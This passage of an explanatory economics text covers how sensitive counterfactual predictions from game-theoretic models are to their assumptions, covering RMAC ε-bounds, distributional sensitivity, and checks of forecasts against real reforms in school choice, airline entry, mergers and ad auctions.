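More elaborate bidding patterns could widen these ranges somewhat. The shifts are proportional to the square root of ε, so reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces them only by a factor of 10. To predict revenue without a reserve to within about 0.01, the analyst would have to be sure that no bidder gives up more than about 0.0000125.

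The reserve makes revenue less sensitive because the price can't fall below 1/2 when the item sells, and because bidders lose more by staying out than by bidding slightly too low. A bidder whose value is 0.05 above the reserve loses 0.05 whenever both it and its rival stay out. This loss is proportional to the size of the mistake, not its square, so only bidders with values very close to the reserve can stay out within the limit ε.

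A seller can use these ranges to decide whether to switch from the existing first-price auction, which earns 1/3, to a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. With ε = 0.001, even the low end of the range is above 1/3, so switching is an improvement. Once ε reaches about 0.004, the low end falls to 1/3, and the seller can no longer be sure of gaining.

Peysakhovich and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 values drawn evenly from [0, 1], with each bidder bidding half its value. They rounded bids to the nearest 0.01 and predicted the revenue of second-price auctions with various reserves and of first-price auctions with two to five bidders. With ε at 0.001 or 0.01, the bounds were much wider than the standard errors. The inferred values also moved up or down by roughly the same amount, as the calculation above implies.

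The bounds let both regrets reach ε because a player's loss is the larger of the two. A referee for the paper by Peysakhovich and colleagues asked why it doesn't use a weighted average instead. If the two regrets had to add up to at most 0.01, values and bids could each shift by only 0.10, and the low end for the auction without a reserve would be 0.17 instead of 0.12.

### Searching for the best and worst cases

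Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that computing the exact bounds is NP-hard, even with ε set to zero and only two logged actions, each with one possible type. Inferring types is trivial in that case, so the difficulty comes from finding the best or worst equilibrium of the new game. The longer version of the paper gives exact programs for small games, including a mixed-integer program for new games with two players and finite lists of types and actions.

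For larger problems, Peysakhovich and colleagues adapt fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player repeatedly responds to the others' average past behaviour.

1. Start with a random type and a random new action for every logged action.
2. For each fictitious player, list every combination of type and new action whose loss is at most ε, given the logged actions and the average of the other players' past choices.
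3. From this list, choose the combination that gives the lowest revenue for the pessimistic prediction, or the highest for the optimistic one.
4. Add the choices to the history and repeat until the averages stop changing.

With ε = 0.01, the player whose logged bid is 0.3 can report any value from about 0.46 to 0.74. In the pessimistic search, the player picks 0.46, and if the others are also underbidding, its new bid is about 0.32.

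If the averages converge, the result is an ε-equilibrium of the revelation game. Peysakhovich and colleagues also prove that no single player could then lower the pessimistic prediction by switching to a combination with a loss strictly below ε. But they don't prove that the averages will converge, and fictitious play can cycle forever in some games.

Even if the averages settle, the search may have missed a more extreme ε-equilibrium. In the example of two chains and a town with room for one shop, suppose the analyst wants the lowest possible chance that A opens. The search could stop where A opens and B stays out, because neither chain can change its choice alone without a large loss. Reaching the equilibrium in which only B opens would require both to change at once. The reported range can therefore be too narrow, which is a serious problem for a method meant to show how wrong a prediction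 could be. Starting from several random guesses reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Schools and group decisions

The school experiment has three students and three schools, A, B and C, each with one place. Every student values A at 5, B at 4 and C at 0. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulate the Boston mechanism and random serial dictatorship, in which students take turns in random order to choose from the remaining places. They then use data from each mechanism to predict outcomes under the other.

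Students have no reason to misreport their preferences under random serial dictatorship, but they can gain by doing so under the Boston mechanism. If everyone listed A first, each student would have an equal chance of each school, worth 3 on average. A student who listed B first instead would be certain to get B, which is worth 4. In equilibrium, some students therefore list B first even though they prefer A.

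An analyst who sees these lists can't tell whether the students who put B first are being strategic or really prefer B. If they are strategic, switching to random serial dictatorship increases truthful reporting by 26%. If they prefer B, the switch has no effect, because everyone was already truthful.

The effect on welfare is also uncertain. If all three students prefer A, every assignment is worth 9 in total, so the switch changes nothing. Suppose instead that two students prefer A and one prefers B, and that all three list their schools truthfully. The Boston mechanism gives A to one of the students who prefer it and B to the student who prefers B, for a total of 10. Random serial dictatorship gives the same total unless the student who prefers B chooses last, which happens a third of the time. The other two have then already taken A and B, and the total is 9, so the average falls to 9.67.

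Predictions in the other direction are much more precise, because lists submitted under random serial dictatorship reveal the students' preferences. The referee pointed out that most of the uncertainty in the first direction does not come from mistakes. It remains when ε is zero, so an analyst could find it by listing the preferences that fit the data. The same applies to uncertainty that arises because the new game has several equilibria. RMAC can handle both problems, but ε mainly measures imperfect choices and, to some extent, incorrect payoffs.

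Hidden values have the same effect in the earlier example of a log of second-price auctions with a reserve of 1/2. In the longer paper's experiment, the bounds are wide for lower reserves and narrower for higher ones.

The longer paper also studies groups of 11 people who choose a point between 0 and 1. Each person has an ideal point and loses the square of the distance between that point and the group's choice. Peysakhovich and colleagues draw 1,000 ideal points, calculate what people would report under three procedures, and ask how far left or right the inferred ideal points could lie.

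- **Mean:** The group takes the average of the reports. If the other ten reports average 0.5, a person can bring the average to exactly their ideal point only if that point is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Everyone else reports 0 or 1, so the log reveals little about their ideal points.
- **Median:** The group takes the middle report. People have no reason to misreport, but those with extreme ideal points lose little if they do, because their report rarely determines the median.
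- **VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves):** The group takes the average, and each person pays for the effect of their report on everyone else. Again people have no reason to misreport, but any misreport changes both the result and the payment.

Suppose the reports are spread evenly, and a person whose ideal point is 1 reports 0.8. Under the median procedure, this changes the result only about 3% of the time and lowers the person's expected payoff by at most 0.0013. Under VCG, the expected loss is 0.2²/11, or about 0.0036. An analyst who allows losses of up to ε = 0.002 therefore could not rule out an ideal point of 1 after seeing a report of 0.8 under the median procedure, but could under VCG. Honest reporting is optimal under both procedures, but the VCG data are more informative about this person because the same misreport leads to a larger loss.

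### How large should ε be?

In an auction, ε is the amount of money a bidder could be giving up on average. Peysakhovich and colleagues describe an ε of 0.01 as a 4% error because they put the winner's average profit at 0.25, but that profit is 1/3 in this auction, which makes the error 3%. However, a bidder decides before knowing whether it will win, and its expected profit averages 1/6, so 0.01 is 6% of what it stands to earn. A bidder with a value below 0.14 expects to earn less than 0.01, so this ε would let it give up its entire expected profit.

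Real bidders may lose much more than this. Nekipelov and colleagues studied Bing advertisers and found that many listings had an inferred regret of up to 40% of the profit from the best fixed bid. In the running auction example, 40% of the average expected profit is 0.067. With an ε that large, predicted revenue without a reserve could fall almost to zero.

RMAC doesn't provide a way to estimate ε, and the referee asked how an analyst would know which values are reasonable. The analyst could calculate the largest ε at which a decision still holds, then judge whether the agents are that careful. For the seller considering a reserve, the largest ε was about 0.004. This judgment is easier to make about professional bidders with millions at stake than about families filling in a school form once.

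The results also depend on which types the analyst allows. In the first-price auction, a bid of 0.495 wins 99% of the time, and raising it to 0.5 would win the remaining 1%. A bidder with a value of 1.99 would gain slightly less than 0.01 by raising its bid, so with ε = 0.01 that value is consistent with the log, although the true value is 0.99. Peysakhovich and colleagues limited values to at most 1 in their experiments. They report that this limit mattered very much, and that some inferred values rose well above 1 when it was higher.

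The referee also warned that seriously wrong payoffs could put the truth outside the bounds, and suggested testing the method on simulated agents with known faults. The paper doesn't include such a test, but the risk-averse bidders from the earlier example, who produce the same first-price log, illustrate the problem. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, they would generate revenue of 0.29. The range for ε = 0.001 is 0.37 to 0.46, which excludes the true revenue, and a seller who relied on it would make a change that loses money.

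To include these bidders' true values, the analyst would need a much larger ε. The bidder with a value of 3/4 bids 1/2, which earns 0.031 less on average than the most profitable bid would. With ε = 0.031, the range for the auction without a reserve is 0.04 to 0.79, which is too wide to be useful. These bidders aren't making mistakes, so modelling their attitude to risk would be better than treating it as a small error.

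Peysakhovich and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes are often systematic and sometimes greatly reduce their payoffs. The smaller Texas power companies made such mistakes. The paper suggests adding models from behavioural economics. Its method, the revelation game, also requires a complete list of types and actions. It covers only games played once, so it can't yet predict decisions that affect later periods, such as building a hotel. Nobody appears to have since applied the method to real data or extended it to games with such decisions.

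### Changing the distribution of unobserved characteristics

In models of entry or school choice, analysts usually assume a particular distribution for the shocks they can't observe, such as the Gumbel distribution in the logit model. They use this distribution both to infer payoffs from the log and to predict choices under the new rules, so the assumption affects the prediction twice. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (Christensen and Connault, 2023) measures how much a prediction depends on the assumed distribution, while keeping the rest of the model, including the assumption that agents make the best choices for their payoffs.

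Let F* be the assumed distribution and F an alternative. One way to measure the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the analyst allows every F for which

∫ ln(dF/dF*) dF ≤ δ.

The analyst finds the lowest and highest predictions across all combinations of payoffs and a distribution F from this set that satisfy the model's restrictions and fit the logged frequencies. As δ grows, this range approaches the one the analyst would get without assuming any particular shape for the shock distribution.

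Searching over all possible distributions sounds impossible, but for fixed payoffs it reduces to finding a few numbers. Let k(U) be the prediction for a shock U, and let g(U) record which logged outcomes the model gives for that shock. The distribution with the highest prediction multiplies the assumed probability of each shock by a weight proportional to

exp([k(U) − λ·g(U)]/η).

Shocks that raise the prediction get more weight. The numbers in λ adjust the weights so that the model still fits the log, and η keeps the distribution within the allowed distance. The analyst then repeats this for different payoffs, and this outer search can still get stuck at a local optimum, as with RMAC.

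In a 2019 version of their paper, Christensen and Connault apply the method to two firms deciding whether to enter a market. In one type of market, exactly one firm is present 75% of the time, and the government plans a tax of 1.5 on any firm that is alone. If the unobserved parts of the firms' profits follow independent normal distributions, the share of these markets with a single firm would fall to 14.3%. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 37.9%. So the analyst can be confident that the tax would cut the share by almost half or more, but can't say much about the exact size of the cut.

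Christensen and Connault interpret δ by comparing it to a shift in the average of a normal distribution. Moving one firm's average profit by μ gives a divergence of μ²/2, so a δ of 0.125 corresponds to a shift of half a unit of profit. The lower bound reaches zero at a δ of about 0.2, or a shift of about 0.63 units. Other distributions at the same distance predict a share of about 32%. For very small δ, the bounds widen in proportion to its square root, as RMAC's do with ε in the auction example.

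They also revisit the simulated firm that receives a subsidy of 0.9 for entering a market. Kalouptsidi and colleagues had shown that if the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks, the response to this subsidy is the same for all payoffs that fit the log. With Gumbel shocks, the subsidy raises the chance of entry from 93.6% to 95.0% when demand is strong. If the distribution can have any shape, the new chance could be anywhere from 93.6% to 100%, so the analyst can rule out a decrease but can't tell how large the increase would be.

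A small change in the distribution can overturn a finding from real data. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss studied marriages in the United States among women born between 1941 and 1968. They estimated how much more women with a college degree gained from the marriage market than women with only some college. For white women, this difference went from negative in the early cohorts to positive in the later ones. In a 2021 version of their paper, Christensen and Connault find that with a δ of 0.01, the difference could be positive or negative for every cohort. The distributions that produced these results looked almost identical to the original when plotted.

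Most of this sensitivity comes from inferring the payoffs. When Christensen and Connault held the payoffs at their original estimates and changed only the distribution, the ranges were much narrower. They also required the distribution to stay the same under certain rearrangements of the types of potential spouse. This narrowed the ranges by about two-thirds for δ up to 1. With this restriction, the data again supported an increase over time at a δ of 0.01. An analyst with good reasons for such a restriction can therefore reach a firmer conclusion without assuming a specific distribution.

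## How accurate have such predictions been when the rules really changed?

Sensitivity checks show how wrong a prediction could be, but measuring its actual error requires recording it before the rules change and comparing it with what happens afterward. Economists have rarely done this. In an early example from the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and colleagues predicted how many people would use BART, a rapid transit system in the San Francisco area, before it opened. Pathak and Shi quote McFadden's later verdict that the forecasts were quite accurate, though "we were lucky to be so accurate" given the standard errors.

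### Boston's school choice reform

Pathak and Shi published their forecasts before Boston's families submitted their lists under the new rules in January 2014, so they could not adjust the model to fit the outcome. For each of two kindergarten grades, K1 and K2, in each of 14 neighbourhoods, they predicted the average child's chance of getting into a highly rated school if the family wanted one, the average walking distance to the assigned school, and the number of children without a place after the first round.

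Their main model was a logit of how families weigh distance, test scores, siblings and other features of a school. They compared it with a heuristic that required no estimation. Apart from its rules for children learning English, the heuristic assumed that families first list a school that the child or an older sibling already attends, then rank the others by official rating, with the nearer school first when ratings are equal.

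The table shows the errors of both methods, first with the applicants Pathak and Shi expected and then with those who actually applied. Pathak and Shi combined the neighbourhoods by adding up the squared errors and taking the square root, so the error in a typical neighbourhood is a little over a quarter of the figure shown.

| Grade and target | Heuristic | Logit model | Heuristic, true applicants | Logit model, true applicants |
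|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1, access to good schools (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| K1, distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| K1, children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2, access to good schools (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| K2, distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2, children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

In K1 the logit model clearly predicted best. In K2 the heuristic did slightly better on two of the three targets, without being fitted to any data. A logit model that let tastes vary between similar families did no better than the simple one.

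Most of the error came from predicting who would apply. Pathak and Shi had used data from the previous four years to project the number and characteristics of applicants. They underestimated how many K2 children were already in the system, partly because they had misunderstood how the district recorded children moving up a grade. Fewer new families applied, after several years of growth. The district also changed its English test, which made fewer children eligible for language programmes. The officials working with Pathak and Shi had not known this would happen.

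With the true applicants, the logit model did at least as well as the heuristic on every target. The heuristic's error for K2 access rose from 13 points to 22 because its mistakes about what families wanted had partly cancelled out the mistakes about who would apply. Its good result in the original test was therefore partly luck.

The forecasts were also too confident. If the K2 model had been correct, its error for children without a place would have been about 7, but it was 41. The model's 95% intervals for that target contained the outcome in only 14% of neighbourhoods. Some of this overconfidence was not caused by the reform. When Pathak and Shi used 2012 data to predict 2013, a period with no change in which schools families could choose, the intervals contained the outcome only about 70% of the time. The K1 error for access was 23 points in that trial, larger than in the year of the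 reform.

Pathak and Shi estimated the model again from the lists families submitted after the reform, to check whether the district's new way of presenting schools had changed families' tastes. The new estimates predicted access, distance and unplaced children about as well as the old ones. This is good evidence that families' preferences stayed the same, or at least similar enough to predict these three outcomes.

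Individual choices were much harder to predict. Even with the true applicants, the logit model predicted the wrong first choice for 54% of K1 children, compared with 59% for the heuristic. But many individual errors cancel out in the totals. In a typical neighbourhood, you would have to move 20% of the logit model's predicted first choices to other schools to match the actual totals, and 41% of the heuristic's.

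The city had used an earlier version of the forecasts to compare several plans, so ranking the plans correctly mattered more than predicting the exact numbers. Pathak and Shi compared pairs of plans on all three targets in every neighbourhood. Nobody could observe the results of the plans that Boston rejected, so they used as a benchmark the logit model estimated from the new lists and applied to the true applicants. The original logit forecasts reversed 16% of the comparisons, and the heuristic reversed nearly a third. With the true applicants, the original logit model reversed only 5%. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have chosen another plan if it had known who would apply.

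Boston was also an unusually easy case. The assignment procedure rewarded honest lists, families had years of experience with it, and the data included complete rankings and home locations. A family's best list didn't depend on what other families did, and a computer could calculate the assignments exactly from the lists. The test therefore supports carrying preferences over to new rules, but it provides little evidence about predicting how agents will respond to one another.

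### Flights from Dallas Love Field

Airlines respond to one another, and the 2014 repeal of the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Love Field, made it possible to check predictions about them. Five years before the repeal, Ciliberto and Tamer had published upper limits on how much each airline's presence could grow. Canen and Song later applied the decomposition method, which relies on markets the law had never covered, to the same data. They made one set of predictions with a linear formula and another with a more flexible estimator.

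The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of 81 affected markets that each airline served. The last column compares 2015 with the original data.

| Airline | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3 | +13 | +46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 | +17 | +50 | +46 |
| Southwest | +51 | +45 | +47 | +47 |
| United | −1 | +4 | +15 | 0 |

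Both versions came within four points for Southwest. Both badly underestimated Delta, and the flexible version also wrongly predicted that American would expand. A forecast of no change for any airline would have missed by 24 points on average, compared with about 13 for Canen and Song's two versions. That advantage comes entirely from Southwest, because the average error for the other three airlines is about 17 points for all three forecasts. Southwest has its headquarters at Love Field, so many people could have guessed that it would expand there, though perhaps not by how much.

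The outcomes all fell within Ciliberto and Tamer's limits. But the limits were almost the same for American and Delta, and one of these airlines stayed out while the other entered nearly half the markets. An airport planner could not have used the limits to tell which of the two would need space.

Delta's entry into dozens of markets may have come from a single decision. From Love Field, Delta flies only to Atlanta, and the data count each onward connection from there as a separate market, so the decision to fly to Atlanta could account for most of the 46 points. Canen and Song also suggest that Delta had changed, since it had taken over Northwest Airlines in the meantime.

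The repeal was not quite the change that the researchers had modelled, because the agreement behind it also reduced the number of gates at Love Field, which limited how many flights airlines could add. Pathak and Shi had a similar problem with the new English test in Boston. Real reforms seldom change just one thing, so comparing a forecast with the outcome tests the analyst's knowledge of the whole reform as well as the model.

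### Prices after mergers

When two competing firms merge, one owner controls both firms' prices. Analysts often predict the effect with a merger simulation, which follows the same three steps as other structural predictions. Analysts first estimate how customers switch between products, then infer each product's cost by assuming that its owner chose the most profitable price, and finally calculate the most profitable prices for the merged firm.

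The second step depends on how the firms behaved before the merger. Suppose two firms sell one product each, and both charge 60. Each sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the other firm's. If the firms compete, a price of 60 is best for each only if a unit costs 40 to make. After a merger, the best price for both products would be 70. But the firms might already have been coordinating their prices to maximize their joint profit. Then a unit must cost 20, and the merger wouldn't change the prices. The analyst can't tell from the prices and sales which case is true.

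This problem seems to occur in practice. In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) used the standard method to predict prices after five airline mergers from the 1980s and found that it was not generally accurate. Peters concluded that much of the error arose because the airlines did not behave as the model assumed. In a working-paper version, which covered six mergers, Peters was more favourable, reporting that standard simulations could account for a large part, but not all, of the price changes. The two conclusions are compatible because a method can explain much of a price change and still give a poor forecast.

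A simulation of a Swedish merger between painkiller makers did much better. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* compares a forecast from the official investigation with prices over the next two years. The model predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by 34%. They raised them by 42%, or 35% in relative terms, so the forecast was far more accurate than assuming no change. A big increase was fairly predictable, though, because the two firms had been the only competitors in the largest part of the market.

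*Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger* compares two models' predictions with what happened after the oil company Tesoro bought BP's Los Angeles refinery in 2013. Petrol prices there changed little, if at all. The data reject the increase predicted by a standard Cournot model, in which every firm accounts for its influence on the price when choosing its output. They do not reject the prediction of a second model, in which some suppliers simply accept the market price. The second model also implied more plausible profit margins, which is a reason to prefer it apart from its better forecast.

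The broadest evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, in which Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues simulated 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods and compared the results with later prices. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than occurred. Even so, Bhattacharya and colleagues found them more effective than structural presumptions, rules of thumb that judge a merger by measures such as market shares. Simulations that get the size of a price increase wrong may therefore still help an authority decide which mergers to worry about.

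This evidence may have come too late to influence some regulators. *Merger simulations in EU merger control* (Andrews and Ormosi, 2025) reports that simulations have been used less in European merger cases since the late 2010s. Both the European Commission and the merging companies had submitted simulations, often with different modelling choices.

### Auctions and sales pay

Online advertising has provided a direct test of a change in auction format. If the seller in the two-bidder example switched from a second-price to a first-price auction, replaying the old bids would predict that revenue doubles to 2/3, because the winner would now pay its own bid. Equilibrium theory predicts no change in revenue.

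In *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021), Goke, Weintraub and colleagues studied websites that made this switch in four groups between 2017 and 2020. They compared prices on those sites with prices on sites that had not yet switched. The average price of an ad immediately rose by 35% to 75%, but after each of the last three switches, the increase disappeared within 30 to 60 days.

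Equilibrium theory's predictions were therefore badly wrong at first and about right two months later. Goke and colleagues attribute the initial jump in prices to bidders who had not yet learned to bid below their values. Prices fell faster after the 2019 switch than after the 2017 switch, and faster still after the 2020 switch, which suggests that bidders were learning from experience elsewhere. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software than for other advertisers.

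The return to the old price level is impressive because these auctions don't meet the usual conditions for the two formats to earn the same revenue, such as all bidders drawing their values from the same distribution. But the data contain only daily totals, so Goke and colleagues could not check individual bids or calculate what replay would have predicted for these websites.

*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) reports another test, a large field experiment at Yahoo. Ostrovsky and Schwarz adapted the theory of optimal auctions to search advertising and used it to guide new reserve prices. Revenue increased substantially, as the theory predicted.

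This supports using the theory to choose a reserve, but it is weaker evidence that the inferred values were accurate, because a seller can choose a good reserve even when those values are fairly inaccurate. In the two-bidder example, the best reserve in a second-price auction is 0.5. A seller who chose 0.4 or 0.6 would lose only 2% to 3% of the maximum revenue, and would still earn over 20% more than with no reserve.

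*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* comes closer to testing the model itself. The researchers first ran an experiment at a large publisher, where setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with having none. They also found signs that advertisers needed to show their ads a minimum number of times. They added this requirement to their model of bidding, predicted the best reserves and ran a second experiment, in which revenue tended to be highest near the predicted reserves. The reserves they would have chosen without the requirement earned nine percentage points less, so the first experiment had revealed a mistake in the assumed payoffs that affected which reserves to set.

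Pathak and Shi mention a similar success outside auctions. Misra and Nair (2011) used a model of salespeople's incentives to design a new pay scheme, put it into practice, and reported that the results matched the model's predictions. This mainly tested how individuals respond to their own pay, which is easier to predict than how competitors respond to each other.

### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and then check whether an analyst could have inferred them. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) used four models of bidding to try to recover the values that experimenters had assigned to bidders in first-price auctions from their bids. A model in which bidders dislike risk and play an equilibrium gave reasonable estimates.

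That is encouraging for the first step of the procedure, inferring types. It is less reassuring about choosing a model, because Bajari and Hortaçsu could compare the estimates with the assigned values. An ordinary log doesn't include those values, so an analyst may be unable to tell bidders who dislike risk from those who don't.

Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, tested the whole procedure with experimental subjects, who played firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter or leave a market. Salz and Vespa estimated payoffs from these decisions, predicted behaviour in a changed version of the game, and had subjects play that version too. They assumed a Markov perfect equilibrium, which rules out cooperation sustained by the threat of punishment. Real players may cooperate in this way, and an analyst who overlooks this could infer the wrong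 payoffs. In most cases, the resulting prediction errors were modest.

This is one of the few direct tests of a prediction about strategic agents under new rules. But Salz and Vespa knew which features affected payoffs because they had designed the game. The researchers who studied Love Field did not have that knowledge.

Other experiments show that a prediction can fail even when the payoffs are known. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. A bidder deciding how long to wait faces the same trade-off between price and the chance of winning as a bidder in a sealed first-price auction. Theory therefore predicts that switching between the two formats won't change prices. But Goke and colleagues cite experiments from 1982 in which prices were higher in the first-price auctions.

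### Which predictions get tested

These tests are not a random sample of predictions, and their selection affects the record in several ways. Forecasts made after the event can look better than they would have at the time, because a researcher who knows the outcome can adjust the model until it fits. Even honest researchers face many choices that can change the prediction. Canen and Song reported results from two estimators, which differed by 16 points for American. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) predicts the effects of three mergers that took place after its data end, and shows that one step in the calculation materially changes the predictions. Publishing the forecast before the event, as Pathak and Shi did, prevents researchers from adjusting the model to fit the outcome.

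Another problem is that we usually observe only the policy that someone chose. Suppose a city compares ten plans that are in fact equally good, using forecasts that are correct on average but typically off by 5 points. The plan with the best forecast will look about 8 points better than it is. If the city adopts it, the outcome will fall short of the forecast, and the forecasting method will appear biased even though it isn't.

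A similar selection effect may have occurred in Boston. For one neighbourhood, Allston-Brighton, the logit model predicted that the adopted plan would give an average K1 child a 96% chance of getting into a highly rated school. With the true applicants, the same model gave a chance of 83%. The city had other reasons for choosing that plan, so the effect was probably smaller than in the example with ten plans.

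The merger record has its own selection problem, because researchers can compare predicted and actual prices only for mergers that went ahead. If a simulation predicts a large price increase, the authority may block the merger unless it has other evidence that the increase will be small. The mergers that go ahead would then tend to raise prices by less than the simulations predicted. This could explain part of the overprediction that Bhattacharya and colleagues found, so their average error may not apply to mergers an authority is still considering.

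Published field experiments may instead make predictions look more accurate than they usually are. A company is more likely to try a new pay scheme or reserve price if its analysts trust the model, and it may be more willing to let them publish a success. But an academic journal may welcome a striking failure. Without a list of all the forecasts analysts made, including those nobody followed up, we can't tell which effect is larger or calculate a typical error from the published cases.
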